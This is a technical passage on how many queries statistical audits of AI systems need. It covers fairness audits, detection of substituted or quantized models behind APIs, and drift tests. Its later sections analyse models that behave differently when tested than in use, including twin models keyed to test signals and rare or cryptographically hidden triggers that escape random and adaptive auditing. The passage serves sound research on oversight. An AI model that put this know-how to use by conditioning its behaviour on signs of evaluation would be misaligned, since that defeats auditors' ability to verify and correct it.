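*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* applies the betting argument to an auditor who is free to change targets and to stop at any time. The preprint defines a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random input from it, scores the model's answer and updates a stake. If no failure mode exists, the bet is at best fair in every round, so the auditor can reject the model as soon as the stake reaches 1/α times its starting value.

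The preprint tested this on a language model that extracts facts about patients' living conditions from clinical notes. The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the threshold was 83%. Suppose an auditor bets that accuracy in some category is 58%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the stake by about 2.5, and each right one by about 0.7. If accuracy really is 58%, the bound on the expected number of queries needed to distinguish it from 83% is about 17. The preprint's adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from its queries to concentrate on those with low accuracy.

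The preprint also reports a separate experiment with failures planted in an AI system's answers to science questions. An auditor who knew where the failures were could reject the system after as few as 15 to 25 observations. Adaptive auditors had to search first, but found the failures much more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. The best adaptive auditor also estimated the failure rate as it went and allowed for a learning period before the first success.

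Passing a model is harder. The auditor has to reject a second null hypothesis, that its own strategy will find a failure mode within m queries and stay on it. A strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed later. The preprint proves that no test that limits errors to α can pass a model before query m with probability greater than α, so the auditor can only begin to collect evidence for a pass at query m.

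A pass also applies only to the strategy the auditor used. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had failure modes. The preprint calls this mathematically correct because the system had passed that audit, but it is a false accept for anyone who wants to know whether the system is sound. The two null hypotheses become exact opposites only if the strategy always finds an existing failure mode eventually and the budget grows without limit. With a finite budget, the guarantee does not limit how often unsound systems pass.

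### Stopping early when the audit has many targets

Some audits have to establish many numbers at once. For example, developers often report a scaling curve, which shows a model's accuracy when it generates k answers and a scoring system picks the one with the highest score. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study how many answers an auditor needs to certify the whole curve. They require a 95% probability that the estimated curve is within 1/32 of the true accuracy at every k up to 64. The guarantee then still holds if a customer chooses k after seeing the curve.

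For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, a standard fixed-size design needs 192,000 generated answers, while a sequential audit needed 79,133. Much of the saving comes from the benchmark being a fixed list. When the model picks from 64 answers, about three quarters of the variation in correctness is between questions, and this variation doesn't add to the sampling error if the auditor returns to every question in every round. Returning to every question doesn't help on its own, because the standard interval doesn't account for the smaller variation. The sequential audit draws two independent sets of answers per question, measures how often they disagree, and stops when the confidence band is narrow enough.

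The preprint also proves lower bounds. If the largest number of answers is K and the permitted error is ε, any valid audit needs at least

7 × K × d(1−δ‖δ) / (32ε)

generated answers on average, where δ is the permitted probability that the band is wrong. The auditor has to rule out a rare answer that scores above all others and changes the result at large k. For the MMLU-Pro study, this minimum is only about 1,190 answers. The preprint's fuller formula adds the cost of telling the questions apart and of the variation within them, but it holds only up to logarithmic factors. It therefore does not show how close 79,133 is to the best possible.

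On 185 stored sets of scored answers, the new audit needed 26% fewer answers than the most efficient competing valid method for K = 64, and 47% fewer for K = 1,024. It produced no wrong bands in 3,255 runs. A formula fitted before the MMLU-Pro study predicted the number of answers to within 0.6%, which helps an auditor who must agree on a budget in advance.

### Fairness audits

Researchers have studied the benefit of choosing queries most closely for fairness audits. They usually measure the demographic parity gap, also called statistical parity, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Most try to estimate this gap to within ε, which is also enough to accept or reject the model if the indifference zone is at least 2ε wide.

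An auditor comparing approval rates between two groups can use fewer queries by choosing how many applicants to draw from each. Suppose a compliant lender's model approves half the applicants in both groups, and a non-compliant one approves 55% in one group and 45% in the other. If the false accept and false reject rates are each limited to 5%, a fixed-size test that draws equally from both groups needs about 1,080 queries. If the auditor instead draws from the whole population and one group makes up only 10% of applicants, the test needs about 3,000, because few of the queries concern that group. Any audit that chooses a group for each query and draws an applicant from it at random needs at least 527 queries on average when the model is compliant.

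In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) studied how many queries an auditor can save by choosing each input. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for any model. An auditor can use fewer by knowing the model class, which is the set of models that the company's model comes from. Suppose the company uses a linear classifier, which approves applicants whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cutoff. The auditor can vary one feature at a time and find where the decision flips by repeatedly halving the search range. If the features follow a known Gaussian distribution, the auditor can calculate the approval rate from a handful of these points.

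Yan and Zhang's algorithm can estimate one group's approval rate to within one percentage point with about 250 queries when there are ten features, according to its formula. Random sampling needs about 9,600 queries for the same precision at 95% confidence when the approval rate is near 50%. With d features and a margin of error ε, the best possible number of queries is on the order of the smaller of d and 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Choosing queries therefore no longer reduces the number substantially once d exceeds 1/ε².

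Yan and Zhang prove a similar lower bound for general model classes. It depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. If d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 1/40, then for some model and population the auditor needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. With fewer, the estimate is off by more than ε at least one time in eight. For very flexible classes, such as large neural networks, random sampling is therefore close to the best an auditor can do in the worst case.

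Choosing inputs by a fixed rule can even take more queries than choosing them at random. Suppose the model may treat each of n people in a group in any way. If an auditor following a fixed rule queries half the group, two models can agree on everyone in that half and disagree on everyone else, so that their gaps differ by at least 50 percentage points. The auditor has to give both models the same estimate, which is off by at least 25 points for one of them. An auditor who picks people at random can get within 25 points using a number of queries that doesn't grow with n.

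### Fairness audits without a known model class

The company may not disclose its model class, or may not stick to it. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) proposes a method that needs no model class. It represents the classifier as a weighted sum of simple patterns in the features and searches for the patterns with large weights. For group fairness, it needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, the same as random sampling. The paper also proves a lower bound on the order of δ/ε², where δ is the permitted probability of a bad estimate. This bound matches the method's dependence on ε, but it gets weaker as the auditor requires a smaller δ, while the number of queries actually needed rises.

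Ajarra and colleagues claim a much better rate of about 1/ε for two other properties, robustness and individual fairness, which both measure how often a small change to the input flips the decision. This rate cannot hold for every classifier. For example, a classifier might approve 75% of applicants in a pattern unrelated to their features. A slightly changed applicant then effectively gets a fresh decision, which differs from the original 37.5% of the time. If the approval rate is 76%, the decisions differ 36.5% of the time. To tell these two classifiers apart, the auditor has to estimate the approval rate, and by the chain rule that takes on the order of 1/ε² queries however the auditor chooses them. The faster rate must therefore depend on some structure that these classifiers lack.

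The experiments favour the Fourier method but are hard to interpret. It had the lowest error for group fairness in all nine combinations of dataset and model, by margins ranging from large (0.006 against 0.077) to slight (0.120 against 0.127). For robustness, random sampling with 1,000 samples had an error of up to 0.333. Sampling noise cannot explain an error that large, because an estimate of a probability from 1,000 independent samples has a standard deviation of at most 0.016. The random-sampling baseline probably estimated a different quantity, in which case the comparison does not show that the Fourier method needs fewer queries.

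Companies also update their models after an audit. Yan and Zhang consider a company that may switch to any model in its class that agrees with the answers it gave the auditor. A guarantee that holds after any such switch can take far more queries than an estimate of the current gap. In the example with n people, the auditor would have to query a fixed share of the group instead of a constant number of people.

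In the preprint *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the company switch to a new class of models, provided it discloses that class to the auditor. The auditor uses random samples of the old model's decisions to find a model in the new class with the same fairness gap. The number of samples needed grows like SP/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where SP is a new measure of how many different patterns of treatment the class can produce across the two groups. For linear classifiers with two features, one of them the protected attribute, SP is about 2.3, lower than the VC dimension of 3, because some of the eight labellings of three people are equivalent in how they treat the groups.

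Ajarra and Basu also prove that finding such a replacement model is impossible for classes with infinite VC dimension. An auditor can still estimate the current model's gap by random sampling, whatever its class.

The table shows how the order of the number of queries depends on the auditor's assumptions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Task | Order of queries | Source |
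|---|---|---|---|
| None about the model | Estimate the gap by random sampling | 1/ε² | Yan and Zhang |
| Linear classifier, d features with known Gaussian distribution | Estimate the gap | min(d, 1/ε²) | Yan and Zhang |
| Class of VC dimension d, at least 1,600 | Estimate the gap in the worst case | at least min(d, 1/ε²) | Yan and Zhang |
| None about the model class | Estimate the gap by the Fourier method | 1/ε² | Ajarra and colleagues |
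| New class with finite SP | Find a replacement with the same gap | SP/ε² | Ajarra and Basu |

An auditor who relies on a model class also takes on the risk that the company's model lies outside it. The 250-query method looks for one flip point per feature. If the model is linear near the inputs the auditor tries but treats some applicants by a separate rule, the method can miss that rule, and its estimate of the gap can be wrong by far more than one percentage point. Random sampling avoids this risk because it draws on the same population that the fairness standard covers.

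## How many queries reveal that a provider has replaced or changed a model?

Many people use language models through a company that runs the model and returns only its outputs. The company can save money by serving a smaller model under the advertised name or by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower precision). *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers. The survey found an endpoint (one model as offered by one provider) that was advertised as GPT-5 but whose outputs matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

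In these audits, an endpoint is compliant if it serves the model the provider claims it does. In a false reject, the auditor accuses an honest provider. In a false accept, the auditor passes an endpoint that serves a different model, so customers keep paying for a model they don't get. The auditor compares the endpoint's outputs with a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or a record of the endpoint's earlier outputs.

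### One named substitute or any other model

Suppose the auditor asks for a number from 1 to k, and the claimed model picks every number equally often. A substitute favours half of the numbers and picks them 60% of the time, so the total variation distance between the two models' answers is 0.1. If the auditor knows which half the substitute favours, they only need to test whether those numbers make up 50% or 60% of the answers. With false accepts and false rejects each limited to 5%, this takes about 265 queries, whatever k is.

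The task is harder if the auditor doesn't know which half of the answers the substitute favours. The audit has to work for every possible half, including one chosen at random. In that case only repeated answers help, because a list of answers that are all different doesn't show which ones are more common. Two answers match with probability 1/k if they come from the claimed model and 1.04/k if they come from the substitute. With n answers there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about n²/(2k), with a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). The 4% excess is large compared with this standard deviation only when n is a large multiple of √k.

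For a distance d, the excess is 4d², so the number of queries is on the order of √k/d². This is the classical result for testing equality when the auditor knows the reference distribution exactly. Liam Paninski proved in 2008 that no test can work with substantially fewer queries against a uniform reference, and later work found tests that achieve this order for any reference. At a distance of 0.1, the auditor needs on the order of 1,000 queries for k = 100 possible answers and 10,000 for k = 10,000. If the auditor must also learn the reference from samples, the number rises to the order of k^(2/3)/d^(4/3) once k exceeds 1/d⁴.

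The auditor still needs an indifference zone, which here means choosing the smallest distance that counts as a substitution.

Classical tests need impractically many queries for free text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible outputs of 50 tokens. Real text uses only a tiny fraction of these, which reduces the number of queries needed. But *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) points out that a small sample may still contain no repeated outputs. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking for short answers from a small set, such as a single digit. An auditor can also reduce each text to a few features, but the test will then miss any difference these features don't capture.

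### When only some requests go to the substitute

A provider can also send only a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. Bugs can likewise degrade only some of the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

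In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues use how often each model gives some telltale answer to calculate how many queries are needed. The calculation is the same as for a grader that raises false alarms, except that the share ε replaces the violation rate, the substitute's telltale rate replaces the hit rate, and the reference's telltale rate replaces the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the substitute receives 10% of requests and gives the telltale answer half the time. If the reference never gives that answer, the endpoint gives it 5% of the time, and a single occurrence proves that something other than the reference is answering. By the zero-failure formula, 59 queries keep false accepts at 5%. The data-processing bound, which also allows for 5% false rejects, is 52 queries. Both numbers grow as 1/ε.

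If the reference gives the telltale answer 20% of the time, the auditor has to detect a rise to 23%. The number of queries then grows as 1/ε² when ε is small, as it does with a grader's false alarms. The lower bound is about 1,010 queries, and a fixed-size test needs about twice as many.

The table shows the number of queries for 5% errors when the substitute gives the telltale answer half the time.

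| Share sent to the substitute | Reference never gives it: lower bound | Reference never gives it: enough | Reference gives it 20% of the time: lower bound | Reference gives it 20% of the time: fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 5 | 14 | about 25 |
| 10% | 52 | 59 | about 1,010 | about 2,030 |
| 5% | 105 | 119 | about 3,900 | about 7,900 |
| 1% | 529 | 598 | about 95,000 | about 193,000 |

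An auditor with a good question therefore needs few queries to detect a complete replacement, but can find it very hard to catch a provider who replaces the model in only 1% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues also give a version of the 1/ε² cost that uses the whole output instead of one telltale answer:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² / (ε²χ²).

Here χ² is the average of (r/p − 1)² over the reference's outputs, where p and r are an output's probabilities under the reference and the substitute. If the substitute produces an output that the reference never does, χ² is infinite and the formula no longer applies, so fewer queries, on the order of 1/ε, may be enough.

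The reference model can occasionally give the telltale answer too, as long as those answers are much rarer than the ones the substitute adds. If the reference gives it once in 1,000 queries, the lower bound on the number of queries needed rises only from 52 to 57 at ε = 10%, but from 529 to 825 at ε = 1%.

However, the auditor has to know that the answer is this rare. Flagging an endpoint at the first telltale answer in 59 queries keeps false rejects below 5% only if the reference gives that answer less than 0.087% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3,450 reference outputs without a telltale answer. These outputs can be reused across many audits, but they are not included in the 59 queries.

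### Asking for random numbers

Zhang and colleagues turn this analysis into an audit called IRIS. The auditor asks the endpoint for something random, such as a digit or a short string of bits, because language models are bad at producing random output and each has its own biases. A classifier scores how unusual each answer would be for the reference, and answers that score high enough count as telltales. Before querying the suspect endpoint, the auditor measures how often known models produce telltales and uses those rates to set the number of queries.

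Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on partial substitution by mixing real outputs from pairs of models, drawn from a set of 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries, the audit falsely rejected 1.7% of honest endpoints and falsely accepted an average of 15% of endpoints where 30% of outputs came from the substitute. The 15% average covers only 218 of the 272 pairs. In the other 54, the models were closely related or the claimed model had no distinctive output patterns. If the audit missed the substitution in all 54, its detection rate over all pairs would be 68% instead of 85%.

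The count of 80 queries is plausible given the bounds. For the substitute in the table at ε = 30%, an audit with IRIS's error rates needs at least 11 queries if the reference never gives the telltale answer, and at least 133 if the reference gives it 20% of the time.

Another measurement on the commercial models came close to the 1/ε rule. Detecting shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries. A share counted as detected if a diluted batch got a more suspicious score than an honest one 95% of the time, which is usually a weaker requirement than keeping both errors at 5%. The number of queries needed for the 80-query audit grows as 1/ε², which Zhang and colleagues accept because the audit controls false rejects more reliably.

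### Comparing free text

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, lets the auditor use ordinary prompts. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects about ten outputs per prompt from both the endpoint and the reference.
2. For each pair of outputs to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. The auditor compares how well outputs match within each of the two samples with how well they match across them. If both samples come from the same model, there should be no systematic difference.
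4. The auditor repeats the calculation many times on two samples from the reference, to find out how large a difference arises by chance.

With 25 prompts, an audit takes 250 queries. At a 5% limit on false rejects, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, so it missed a typical change 22.6% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text later.)

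By the data-processing bound, an auditor can reach these error rates in 250 queries only if the change produces at least 0.0072 units of KL divergence per query. That is nearly twice the divergence per conversation of the 2% chatbot from the 1% chatbot. Some changes produce much less. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor of a commercial endpoint often must, their test detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely better than rejecting at random.

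In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They lowered the false-reject limit to 1% and accepted either of two common precisions as genuine. They repeated each test on ten samples and counted an endpoint as failing if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint only once, which makes an audit look more like normal traffic. The auditor also runs a genuine copy of the model to generate 100 reference outputs per prompt. The auditor scores every output based on how highly the genuine model ranks its tokens, then finds where the endpoint's output falls among the 100 reference scores for that prompt. If the endpoint serves the same model, these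 positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The auditor rejects the endpoint if they are clearly uneven.

An audit therefore takes 100 queries to the endpoint and 10,000 outputs from the auditor's own copy, so it works only for models whose weights are public. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to the substitute from 0% to 100%. The detection rate, averaged over all shares, was 86% to 90% for a hidden prompt that removes the model's safeguards and 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 4.9%, no better than the 5% expected from random rejection.

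### Choosing questions that separate models

The chain rule for adaptive audits implies that no strategy can learn more per query than its most revealing input provides. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*KBF*, 2026 preprint) look for such inputs at the edge of what the claimed model knows. They ask it for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions to which it always gives the same answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a consistent mistake can identify a model even better than a fact that every model gets right.

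The auditor then asks the reference these questions again and measures how often its new answers disagree with its earlier ones. The 99% upper confidence limit on this rate is the highest disagreement rate the audit treats as compliant. An endpoint fails if its number of disagreements would have a probability below 5% at that rate.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models, using between 105 and 681 questions per model and sending up to ten in each request. They flagged all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same or a lower price class, and none of the 16 honest endpoints failed. By the rule for zero-failure records, zero failures in 16 trials are compatible with a false-reject rate of up to 17%. A later test of 28 more honest endpoints also produced no failures, which lowers the limit to 6.6% if all the trials are independent.

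In the field, the audit flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, including six that sold Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the cutoff. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the audit flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This pattern fits deliberate substitution, but Fang and colleagues caution that identifying the cause takes further evidence.

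Some of these differences were large enough to detect with far fewer questions. One platform's Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the stored answers 13.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference. Telling these rates apart with 5% errors takes at least 27 questions, and the audit used 224. The extra questions help detect closer substitutes and partial substitution. But a two-round version of the audit reached 95% detection only when the cheaper substitute received 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair, or 22% to 55% for a substitute of the same class. Because the reference's own answers sometimes differ from the stored ones, the number of questions needed to detect a small share grows as 1/ε². All ten questions in a request also go to the same model, so they provide less evidence about routing than ten separate requests would.

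Chauvin and colleagues use even more sensitive prompts to test whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most probable next token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

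In the ideal case, the two answers are equally likely before the change and only one remains after it. An auditor who flags a change when all n answers are the same never misses a change, and the false-reject rate is 2 × (½)ⁿ, or 3.1% with six queries. Chauvin and colleagues prove that with n answers from before and n from after, the false-accept and false-reject rates must add up to at least (½)ⁿ⁺¹, so their simple test is close to the best possible for this kind of change.

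In practice, each check uses 15 one-token queries, with five inputs sent three times each. Before the first check, the auditor runs the search, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints, and collects 50 answers to each input. In tests on slightly altered open models, a changed model got a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. That figure (the ROC AUC in the table below) averages over all possible cutoffs, so it isn't an error rate.

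Chauvin and colleagues checked 54 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a switch to a different model recorded in the provider's changelog. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Without such a rule, a daily check with a 5% false-reject rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year for every unchanged endpoint. The method doesn't work for most reasoning models, which write a long hidden chain of thought before the first visible token.

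| Test | Queries to the endpoint | False rejects | False accepts | Field result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 5% limit | 22.6% (median) | 11 of 31 endpoints flagged |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 5% limit | 10% to 95%, depending on the change | 2 of 4 endpoints flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues, 30% share | 80 | 1.7% | 15% on 218 of 272 pairs | 14 of 15 pairs of providers told apart |
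| Fang and colleagues | 105–681 questions | 0 of 16 | 0 of 155 | 7 of 28 endpoints flagged |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | ROC AUC 0.9 | ROC AUC 0.9 | 8 of 54 endpoints changed |

The false-accept rates can't be used to rank the tests, because they come from different models and different kinds of change. For example, detecting an 8-bit version of the same model is much harder than detecting a different model.

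### Exact equality and honest providers

Fang and colleagues compared their audit with others in tests that included honest endpoints with ordinary changes of setting, such as a customer-support prompt or a different temperature. Model Equality Testing rejected 29 of 30 honest endpoints. IRIS rejected 6 of 30 and missed 12 of 60 substitutions. Fang and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods and have an interest in the result, but the 29 rejections are easy to explain because a new prompt or temperature changes the distribution of outputs, which makes the hypothesis of equal distributions false.

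Small technical differences have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of GPU, and their test rejected 6% to 9% of the time instead of 5%. At one provider, Gao and colleagues' test rejected Mistral in every run because the endpoint omitted the leading space from each output. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

A 5% limit on false rejects holds only for endpoints whose outputs have exactly the same distribution as the reference. Suppose the reference gives a certain answer 20% of the time and an honest provider's hardware raises this to 20.5%. A one-sided test of equality rejects this provider more often as the number of queries grows, from about 11% of the time with 1,000 queries to 35% with 10,000 and 99% with 100,000.

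Auditors can prevent this by stating how much change they will tolerate. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build such a tolerance into a sequential test. For each prompt, a scoring function rates the outputs of the original and the current model, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier prompts, tries to tell the two sets of scores apart. The auditor's stake is then multiplied by

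(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^t,

where t is the tolerance. The distance between the models is the largest average difference in φ that any such network can find. If it is at most t, the numerator averages at most 1 + t, which is never more than e^t. The bet is then at best fair, so flagging a change at a twentyfold stake keeps false rejects at or below 5%, as in other betting tests.

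With zero tolerance, this test detected models whose safety training had been partly undone, catching almost 80% of even the least altered ones within 2,000 prompts. On unchanged models, false rejects stayed below 5%. Richter and colleagues then set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance that a change in sampling settings alone produced, and tested five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. The test flagged all five every time. Detection fell to almost zero as they raised the tolerance towards each version's own distance from the original.

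The guarantee depends on measuring that distance correctly. For one of the five versions, the test flagged 3 of 24 runs at two settings where the estimated distance was within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues calculate that the chance of this is at most 8.6% if the estimate is exact.

A tolerance also increases the number of queries an audit needs, because it narrows the gap between compliant and non-compliant endpoints. In the telltale example, the auditor had to distinguish a rate of 20% from 23%. If a compliant endpoint's rate may be as high as 21%, the lower bound rises from 1,010 queries to about 2,300. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2011 that, for arbitrary distributions over k answers, allowing a tolerance raises the number of queries needed from the order of √k to k/ln k when the distance and tolerance are fixed. Richter and colleagues avoid most of this increase by comparing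 only the scores for one behaviour.

### Differences that do no harm

None of these tests measures whether a change makes the model worse. On a coding benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy (R² of about 0.39). Zhang and colleagues distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, which they attribute to quantization and differences in low-level software. The test cannot identify which of these providers, if any, saved money at their customers' expense.

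A flagged change can even be an improvement. Richter and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with a model built for multilingual use and monitored the translations. Their test detected the replacement in nearly every run after 100 prompts, and the average translation score rose from 0.17 to 0.30.

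## When can no number of queries be enough?

The data-processing inequality gives the lower bound n ≥ d(1−α‖β) / KL(P0‖P1), which is the evidence an audit needs divided by the evidence one query provides. The more alike the compliant and non-compliant models are, the smaller the divergence and the larger n must be. If both models give the same distribution of outputs for every query the auditor can send, the divergence is zero and no finite n satisfies the bound.

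A more direct argument leads to the same result. The verdict depends only on the transcript, so an auditor who gets the same distribution of transcripts from a model that should pass and one that should fail rejects both with the same probability. The false accept and false reject rates then add up to 1, as they do with no queries. A very small difference between models can take an impractical but finite number of queries to detect. For example, telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 1.001% takes about a billion conversations.

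*What Can Verifiable Decapsulation Tests Certify?* (2026), a preprint on testing cryptographic software, contains a theorem about certifying that a program carries out a certain internal step. If another program skips the step but produces the same transcripts, the false-accept and false-reject rates of any black-box certifier add up to at least 1, however many queries it makes. The theorem covers only classes of programs that contain such a pair. An impossibility claim about AI audits likewise depends on whether a non-compliant model produces the same transcripts as a compliant one.

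### The identifiability theorem

Statisticians call a property identifiable if systems that differ in it never produce the same distribution of data. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint, asks whether alignment is identifiable from tests. Alignment here is a property of how a model would behave in every possible interaction, including those that no test covers. The theorem has three assumptions:

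1. The auditor observes behaviour only on a finite set of interactions, which leaves out some that can occur in use.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
3. Two different models behave identically on the tested interactions and differently on others.

So no test restricted to those interactions can tell the two models apart. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the auditor's choices and the model's responses, averaged over the signal. All of these are the same for both models on the tested interactions.

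The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the twin exists. It doesn't need the second. For example, a model that nobody has tested in Portuguese may fail in Portuguese without reacting to any sign of a test.

The theorem applies when testing can never reach some part of the model's use, however many queries the auditor sends. The word "finite" in the first assumption can obscure this. Suppose instead that the auditor draws queries at random from the same source as users' conversations, and the model treats both alike. Then two models that behave differently in 1% of use also behave differently in 1% of queries, and a finite number of queries can tell them apart.

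Santos-Grueiro similarly limits the claim to black-box evidence, so white-box probes might still separate the twins. Identifiability could also return if the possible models were too simple to react to context. The theorem does not show that testing is useless, that benchmarks are flawed by design or that a model that passes is deceptive. Training might favour simple models and so rarely produce a twin. Santos-Grueiro responds to this objection with a small language model deliberately trained to behave in two ways. It shows that such twins can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

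A simulated navigation task in the preprint shows how large the hidden difference can be. Across 100,000 test runs, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and a conditional one 0.008%. When conditions differed slightly from the tests, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.4%.

### How much can behaviour change between testing and use?

A model can react to a test only through what it observes. By the data-processing inequality, its behaviour therefore cannot differ between testing and use by more than its observations do. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as

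TV ≤ √(2I),

where TV is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in testing and in use. I is the mutual information between its observations and the setting, in natural-log units, when testing and use are equally likely. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If I is 0.005, the violation rates in testing and in use differ by at most 10 percentage points.

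Comparing total variation distances directly gives a simpler version. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to be a test or real use, and someone who sees exactly what the model sees has to guess which it is. If the best possible guess is right 55% of the time, the distance between what the model sees in testing and in use is 0.1, and the violation rates again differ by at most 10 points. This bound helps with rare violations only if tests resemble real use very closely. To rule out a rise from 1% in testing to 2% in use, for example, the best guess could be right at most 50.5% of the time.

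### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

Often the auditor can query the dangerous inputs but rarely does. Srivastava studies models with a trigger, a condition on the input that makes the model behave differently than usual. Triggers can be unintentional. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and then sells it to someone in a snowy region.

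The auditor draws queries at random from the test distribution and estimates the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves differently when the trigger is present, and proves that for at least one of them the average error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1−ε)^m.

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of queries.
- ε is the largest share of test queries that contain the trigger.
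- δ is the smallest share of inputs in use that contain it.
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it.

The proof applies the two-point method to the models' losses in use, which differ by at least δL. Both models give the same answers to queries without a trigger, so the auditor cannot tell them apart if none of the m queries contains one. This happens with probability at least (1−ε)^m.

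Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test queries but in 20% of inputs after deployment, and the unsafe model breaks the rule exactly when the trigger is present. The model then breaks the rule on 0.01% of test queries and 20% of inputs after deployment.

| Queries | Chance of seeing no trigger | Smallest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 1.8 percentage points |
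| 46,052 | 1.0% | 0.05 percentage points |

If the auditor gives a verdict instead of an estimate, the false-accept and false-reject rates add up to at least (1−ε)^m after m queries. Keeping each rate at or below 5% takes at least 23,025 queries.

Srivastava also states that seeing the trigger with probability 1 − η requires ln(1/η)/ε queries, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. For an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a 99% chance of detection, the formula gives about 46,000. The exact minimum comes from the formula for a zero-failure record. It is only two queries lower in this example, but if half of all test queries contain the trigger, 7 queries are enough and Srivastava's formula gives 10.

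A query containing a trigger helps the audit only if the model's answer reveals that the model is unsafe. If the unsafe model breaks the rule on one trigger input in ten, ε in these formulas becomes ε/10, and detection takes about 460,000 queries.

The number of queries needed depends on ε, not δ, so a trigger that affects most users is no easier to find in testing than one that affects few. The auditor usually doesn't know ε, and any fixed number n of queries fails if ε is far below 1/n. At ε = 0, the trigger never appears in testing. Unless the auditor can assume some positive minimum for ε, no number of random test queries is enough.

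### Does choosing the inputs help?

For an auditor who chooses each query after reading the earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound. In the worst case, the average error is at least

(εL/4)(1−mε).

With 1,000 queries and the same ε and L, this bound is about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random queries. In the cases used to derive the bound, an auditor who sent no queries and always reported zero risk would be off by only about 0.01 points on average. The bound therefore doesn't show that an adaptive auditor can miss a large risk.

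The weakness arises because the proof places triggers at random, so that no earlier answer helps the auditor predict where the next one is. If the distribution of inputs in use is fixed in advance, random placement also means that triggers make up, on average, only a share ε of those inputs. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that the large gap between testing and use then depends on computational assumptions. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava proves that every input in use could contain a trigger while no auditor with realistic computing power could find one through queries alone.

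A large gap can also arise without cryptography if the auditor doesn't know what users will ask. Suppose a chatbot covers 10,000 topics, and always breaks the rule on one of them and never on the others. One customer uses it only for that topic. An auditor who doesn't know which topic it is has at most a 10% chance of finding it with 1,000 queries, in whatever order they try the topics. With m queries, the two error rates add up to at least 1 − m/10,000, so keeping both at 5% takes at least 9,000 queries. That is fewer than the 23,025 needed with random queries because this auditor never tries the same topic twice.

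### Proving that a violation never happens

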